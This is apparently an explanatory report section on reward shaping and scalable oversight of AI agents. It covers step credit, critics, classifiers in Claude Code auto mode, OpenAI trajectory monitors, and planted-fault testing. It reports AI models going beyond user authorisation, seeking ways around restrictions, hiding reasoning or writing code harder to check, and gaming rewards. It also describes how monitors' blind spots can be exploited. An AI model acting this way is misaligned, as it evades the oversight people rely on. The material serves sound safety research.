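Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the developer sets the potential at the end of every run to zero, the total is −Φ₀. All attempts from the same starting point then receive the same total bonus, so the bonus can't change which behaviour is best. With γ below 1, the discounted bonuses cancel in the same way. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best behaviour under the original reward remains the best with the bonus added. They also proved that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment.

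TRACE's basic credit nearly has this form. Its credits add up to log(first gap / last gap), so useless searches add nothing to the total, although the total still depends on where the run ends. But a search may only list links, and the correct answer becomes more probable only when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore average each step's credit with that of the next few steps, and acknowledge that the credits then no longer cancel exactly. If two idle steps come just before one that earns 0.9, averaging over three steps without discounting gives each idle step 0.3.

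In TRCA, Zhang and colleagues use a list of requirements that a language model writes before training. One part of the reward gives a step credit for each requirement it meets, even if an earlier step already met it. The other part, a change in potential, gives credit only the first time a requirement is met. But the requirement then stays counted as met, so an agent that later undid the work would lose no credit from this part.

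### What the guarantee does not cover

Potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour scores highest under the original reward, even if that behaviour involves cheating. If the highest-scoring pipeline run drops the guest orders, it will still score highest after shaping.

For the same reason, a bonus of this form can't teach an agent to avoid bad conduct that the original reward ignores. To discourage an agent from deleting another team's files, the developer has to score runs that include the deletion lower than equally successful runs that don't. That changes which behaviour is best, which this kind of bonus can't do. A developer who wants step scores to improve conduct therefore has to give up the guarantee and rely on the judge being right.

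The proof also applies only to the best possible behaviour, not to what an agent will learn from a limited number of attempts. Nor does it cover GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group. If all eight attempts fail, but four end with a bonus of 0.01 and four with 0.02, dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of −1 and +1. The whole update then comes from the bonus. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this difference, but other methods rescale the bonuses step by step, which the proof doesn't cover either.

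*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) trained three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on ALFWorld, adding a potential-based bonus for predicting the next observation. In every run, the agent's predictions became almost perfect and its success on the tasks fell to zero. The attempts ran to the step limit. An agent that stays where nothing changes can easily predict what it will see next.

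The decision-model scores have no such guarantee. Fan and colleagues note that their credit is not potential-based and can change what the agent finally learns. They expect it to remain aligned with the task because repeated and useless steps get low scores. In their experiments, the share of looking, checking and examining steps fell from 23% to 3%. That is good evidence for ALFWorld, where a useless step is easy to recognise, but an agent on a long coding run has many more ways to appear productive without making progress.

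### Scoring actions and scoring reasoning

An agent's step usually contains both reasoning and an action, and it matters which of them the judge scores. In 2026, OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded its models' private reasoning, the text a model writes for itself before it acts or answers, during some of their training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the finding.

An agent's reasoning is one of the few places where a reviewer can learn why it did something. A reviewer who reads the agent's false claim at step 137 that every order has a customer at least knows what to check. If a judge gave low scores to reasoning that mentions an unchecked assumption, the agent could raise its score by checking its assumptions or by no longer writing them down. Leaving them out is easier, but it would not change the join.

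Scoring an action carries less of this risk because an edit changes the files, and a program can inspect them. The agent generally has to make a different edit to get a better score, but it may also learn to make a bad edit look harmless. The models that Wen and colleagues trained, for example, learned to write faulty code that was harder to check. Reasoning has no direct effect outside the record, so better wording alone can raise its score.

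Both decision-model methods mostly avoid grading the reasoning. The judge receives only the actions and their results, so the model can't get a higher score just by writing reasoning that sounds better. The scores still affect the reasoning indirectly. Liu and colleagues apply each action's advantage to all the text the model generated for that step, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a high-scoring action.

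A judge that sees only the agent's actions, and not its reasoning, will miss some flawed plans and inferences until they lead to a bad edit. Annotators of the failed coding runs counted such flaws as errors in their own right. A developer can have a separate model check the reasoning for problems without using its verdict as a reward. But if the developer then trains the agent until that model stops finding problems, the verdict becomes a reward.

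## Helping people judge work they cannot read in full

A developer who doesn't trust a machine to judge the work can have people judge it and use machines to reduce how much they have to read. Software can pick out the steps worth checking or split the work into pieces short enough to judge. Another model can read the work first and point out likely mistakes, but the person then relies on a model that also makes mistakes.

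### Choosing which steps to read

A reviewer who reads a random 20 of the 200 steps in the pipeline run has a 10% chance of reading the faulty edit at step 137. A monitor, a program or model that flags suspicious steps, can improve those odds. Suppose it flags 5% of all steps and catches 70% of the bad ones. The reviewer then reads about 10 steps instead of 20 and has a 70% chance of reading the faulty edit.

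In the earlier training example, this monitor would flag 5,120 of the 102,400 steps in each update. At the pace of TRAIL's annotators, a first pass through the flagged steps would take 119 to 230 hours, compared with 2,400 to 4,600 for all of them. Over 300 updates, that comes to between 36,000 and 69,000 hours, which a large company could pay for. The total would probably be higher, because judging step 137 properly means going back to step 46.

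Most of the flags would be false alarms. If one attempt in ten contains a single bad step, each update has about 51 bad steps, and the monitor flags 36 of them. Reviewers would therefore check about 140 harmless steps for every bad one, and they may not recognise the bad one when they see it. Participants in Dissanayake's experiment fixed 39% of the silent defects. If reviewers caught the flagged bad steps at that rate, they would find 14 of the 51.

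The 15 bad steps that the monitor misses can do lasting damage, because training may reward the attempts that contain them. Suppose 70% of faults are of kinds that the monitor always flags, and 30% are of kinds that it never flags. If developers penalise the faults that reviewers confirm, the agent will learn to avoid the kinds that get flagged and keep making the others. The monitor's catch rate then falls towards zero, although the monitor hasn't changed. Reviewers could notice this by reading some unflagged steps. Reading a random 1% of them would take 23 to 44 hours per update and would find a missed fault about once every seven updates.

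Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter first answers only yes or no, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flags. The fast filter alone raised false alarms on 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. That 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, all real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

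In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It would never have examined the edit at step 137, because auto mode lets the agent change files inside the project without a check, on the grounds that people can review those changes later. This sensibly saves computing on routine work, but it means that whoever reads the final diff has to catch the faulty join.

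### Breaking the work into pieces

Three years after Leike and colleagues raised the problem of scoring an AI-written novel, OpenAI researchers tried the related task of summarising novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had a model summarise small sections of a book, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries, which they could do quickly without having read the whole book. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books.

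Suppose a novel has 100,000 words and every summary condenses 1,000 words into 100. The model writes 100 summaries of the text, 10 summaries of those and 1 at the top. A person can judge any one of these 111 summaries by reading the roughly 1,000 words it condenses. Judging all of them would take 111,000 words of reading, more than the novel itself, but people can share the work, and a reward model trained on a sample of their judgements can judge the rest.

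Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study when judgements of short pieces are enough. In their setting, a high-level policy sets subgoals and a low-level policy carries them out. People can give feedback only on outputs below a certain size. When that feedback is numerical, their algorithm learns from scores on the short pieces with sublinear regret, which means that the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy grows more slowly than the number of attempts. The average loss per attempt therefore shrinks towards zero.

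If people only say which of two outputs is better, they have to give feedback at the higher level as well as on the short pieces. The pipeline example may show why. Comparisons could identify the agent's best rewrite of the join and its best new index, but not which of the two improves the pipeline more. Scores on a common scale, such as 8 and 5, would show which does.

The limit in this theory is on length, but the faulty join is hard to judge even though the edit is only a few lines long. Suppose a developer divides the pipeline run into pieces and gives each to a different reviewer. In one piece, the agent inspects the tables and finds that every order has a customer, which is true of the tables it looked at. In another, the agent relies on this finding to rewrite the join, which is valid if the finding holds. Both reviewers approve and miss the fault, because no piece includes the fact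 that the tables were only a sample.

Book summaries can fail the same way. A summary of chapter 2 may reasonably leave out a detail that seems minor but later explains the ending. Splitting up the work is safest when doing each piece well is enough to make the whole good. Otherwise, someone also has to check how each piece depends on the others.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered hierarchical reinforcement learning a promising approach to oversight, but noted that subagents might not serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent might not serve a person's. Anthropic encountered this problem in practice with Claude Code's auto mode. When Claude Code delegates part of a job to a subagent, the main agent's instruction appears where the classifier expects the user's request, so everything in it looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment before the subagent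 starts, when the classifier can still compare it with the user's request, and reviews the subagent's full list of actions at the end.

### Asking before the agent acts

People can also make small decisions before there is any work to judge. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) use this approach to help people who want a website but can't program. From a one-line request, a model builds a tree of topics, such as the site's main functions and its design, and asks about one topic at a time. The user only has to choose or rank options, and can answer "don't care" or "don't know". After each topic, the model summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. At the end, a model writes a requirements document that a coding agent can work from.

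To test this, the researchers had models write requirements documents for real websites and treated those documents as what the user wanted. Another model played the user in 37 test cases. The score is the share of the user's requirements that the finished document met, as judged by a language model.

| Model writing the document | Coding agent, no questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of small questions |
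|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% compares Gemini's score of 0.554 with its score of 0.359, the weakest baseline in the table. Compared with a coding agent that asked no questions, the gains for the three models were 39%, 4% and 19%. Two of the three did worse after an ordinary conversation than with no questions, so the form of the questions seems to matter.

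The researchers also had a coding agent build websites from the documents. A model judge scored the websites at 0.656, up from 0.338 without the questions, but human judges' scores rose only from 0.453 to 0.520. The human judges scored only the websites that ran, which may explain part of the difference. The study's only real user was a non-expert who worked through 10 cases. The documents improved as that person answered more questions.

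Zhou and colleagues then used the answers as a training signal, penalising the questioning model for every "don't care". They reasoned that a good question is one the user has a view on. The penalty raised the average score only slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding rewards from an evaluator that knew the user's intent brought it to 0.559. The answers again came from a simulated user, but people could give this kind of feedback without reading any of the agent's work.

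The finance team could have said in seconds what should happen to orders with no customer record. But the agent in the pipeline run believed there were no such orders, so it had no reason to ask. Asking questions beforehand helps with choices that someone can foresee. Zhou and colleagues did not study supervision of the code itself. They also warn that the method can build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal.

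### Critics that point out mistakes

Confirming a mistake is often easier than finding it, so a model that points out possible mistakes could help a reviewer even if it is sometimes wrong. An early experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) supported this. People who could chat with an unreliable assistant while answering difficult exam questions and timed questions about long passages did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it.

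OpenAI applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and says what is wrong with them. People who can't see a bug can't tell whether a critique has missed it, so contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. They also ran an existing critic on each bug and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three tries, which made the bugs noticeably subtler. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI followed the usual method from there, training a reward model on the rankings and using reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT against its scores.

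CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers, drawn from the contractors who helped train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the bugs they missed mostly to the brevity of the reviews, then to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. On code containing ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases.

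The critic also invented bugs and complained about trifles far more often than people did. Longer critiques catch more real bugs and contain more false ones, so the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and picked the one with the highest value of

score of a critique = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. The researchers did not know which bonus size would be best for training, because testing each one would have meant collecting feedback again. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's, they were no more complete but had fewer invented bugs, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

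A critic can also help select which answers people should review again. The researchers ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. Where it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison combines two benefits, because the critic selected the answers and its critiques directed reviewers to possible problems.

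None of this involved agents. The code was usually short, with no other files to consult, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread over many lines. They also did not test whether a model trained with the improved feedback would write better code. They warn that it might not, since a critic can introduce its own consistent errors into the labels.

In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike (2024), a co-author who had since left OpenAI, described a harder test. People judged whether programs were correct, with or without the critic, and could neither run the code nor write tests. They were more accurate on average with the critic, but the difference was within the noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'". Finding more bugs had not clearly led people to better judgments of correctness, which training needs.

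In the same talk, Leike framed the problem as answering yes-or-no questions without an answer key, such as whether an agent harmed a person at some point in a long run. For now, a developer can sometimes get the answer by paying a better expert or running the code. Leike expects developers to run out of better experts eventually, and nobody should test whether an agent harms people by giving it the chance. Planting flaws in a piece of work partly substitutes for an answer key, because the altered version is almost certainly worse than the original, even if nobody knows how good the original was. Leike cautions that it is difficult to make planted flaws resemble natural ones.

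Leike also described experiments in which a small model stood in for the human supervisor of a larger one. The larger model learned from the small model's labels and did clearly better than it on some language tasks, but little better at predicting which of two responses people prefer. He takes this as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working once models are more capable than the people rating them, though he notes that people differ from small models.

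Another of the experiments tested a way to make a model's work easier to check. Researchers trained one model to solve school mathematics problems and convince a small verifier that its solutions were right. They trained a second model to convince the verifier of wrong solutions, and trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution judged the first model's work more accurately and more quickly. Training a model only for correct answers had made people less accurate, much as Wen and colleagues found with code. But the first model performed well below what it could have achieved on the problems.

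More recent evidence on critics for agents' work is mixed. In Rosset's study, a verifier's comments helped an annotator notice a real oversight. But judge models still often identify the wrong step as the cause of a failed run, and a redesigned display left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that researchers have found that the benefits of teaming people with AI depend heavily on the task.

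### What users of coding agents do

People who work with agents every day monitor them selectively. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

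Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This seems plausible, although some of them may just have changed a default setting they found annoying. The interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. That is unremarkable for the median turn, which lasts 45 seconds, but the longest turns, about one in a thousand, had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026.

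Among developers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic says this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It had to rely on Claude to classify the tool calls, and could not see any review that happened later.

By August, Anthropic had largely stopped relying on step-by-step approval as a safeguard for ordinary users. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of plans. A plan is short, comes before the work, and concerns something the user understands. The questions in Zhou's method are easy to answer for the same reason.

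Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The gap may be smaller in practice because the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and because Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

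### Monitoring the whole run

Even a careful check of every action can miss a harmful sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that earlier tests had not revealed. It often kept looking for ways around restrictions where previous models would have stopped. Some of its steps looked acceptable individually, but nobody would have approved the combined result. The deletion of the guest orders at step 120, followed by the new join at step 137, would be a small example of this pattern.

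OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and added a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company rated all the misses as low severity. It did not publish a catch rate. The replay also used the kinds of failure that had prompted the safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how well they would catch new kinds.

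In August, after a security incident involving its agents and the company Hugging Face, OpenAI extended its monitoring further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the full sequence of actions. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages staff. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a good rule for work that people can't read in time, because staff don't have to prove that something is wrong before pausing it.

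OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, though the share varies substantially between types of work. A batch of attempts that takes 1,000 GPU-hours to generate would need about 200 more for monitoring. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. Previously, it concentrated on the work it considered riskiest.

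A developer can manage 20%, whereas having people read every step would take years of work. But the investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. They don't look for honest mistakes in permitted edits, such as the faulty join, so people would still have to find those by reviewing the result.

### When the helper misses what the agent missed

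A second check is most valuable when it catches what the first one missed. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier let 116 of the 1,053 commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently also harder for people to recognise. Requiring both to approve would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

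The same problem arises between models. Suppose three monitors each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are independent, 2.7% of faults will get past all three. But if 20% of faults are of a kind that none of them can recognise, just over 20% will get past all three, and adding a fourth like them will hardly help. Models trained on similar data could easily share such a blind spot with one another and with the agent, so a critic might accept that every order has a customer for the same reason the agent did.

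*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026) proposes pooling several overseers, in case no single one fully understands the agent. A collective penalty from the overseers counts against the agent's preference for an action, and a parameter, λ, sets the penalty's weight. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the overseers. As λ rises, its choices move towards a cautious default action. Pooling can make up for one overseer's ignorance, but not for an assumption that all the overseers share.

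Developers can try to make the helper's mistakes different from the agent's by controlling what the helper reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier sees, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something. Anthropic also removes tool output, since a malicious web page could contain instructions aimed at the classifier. The classifier did better on the test of overstepping actions without this material. A critic checking the pipeline run would need the tool output, though, because it contains the evidence against the agent's claim about customers.

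Someone also has to judge the helper. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study chains in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They treat oversight as a game and estimate the overseer's chance of winning from the difference in ability between the two sides. Smaller gaps in ability between levels make each check more likely to succeed, but each added level can also fail. If a chain has three levels and each succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 73% of the time. They calculate the number of levels that gives the best odds of success under different conditions.

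Leike is more optimistic. He argues that if bad behaviour is easier to detect than to produce, a monitor about as capable as the agent should be able to catch it, provided developers have drawn out the monitor's full ability. He offered this as a bold claim for his audience to dispute. The argument applies better to deliberate misconduct than to honest mistakes, because a monitor of equal ability has no particular advantage in spotting a mistake that the agent missed.

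Planted faults let people measure a helper without judging its work case by case. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into real coding runs to test auto mode's classifier. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A data team could similarly plant twenty joins that drop rows and count how many the monitor flags. The result would apply only to faults like those the team thought to plant.
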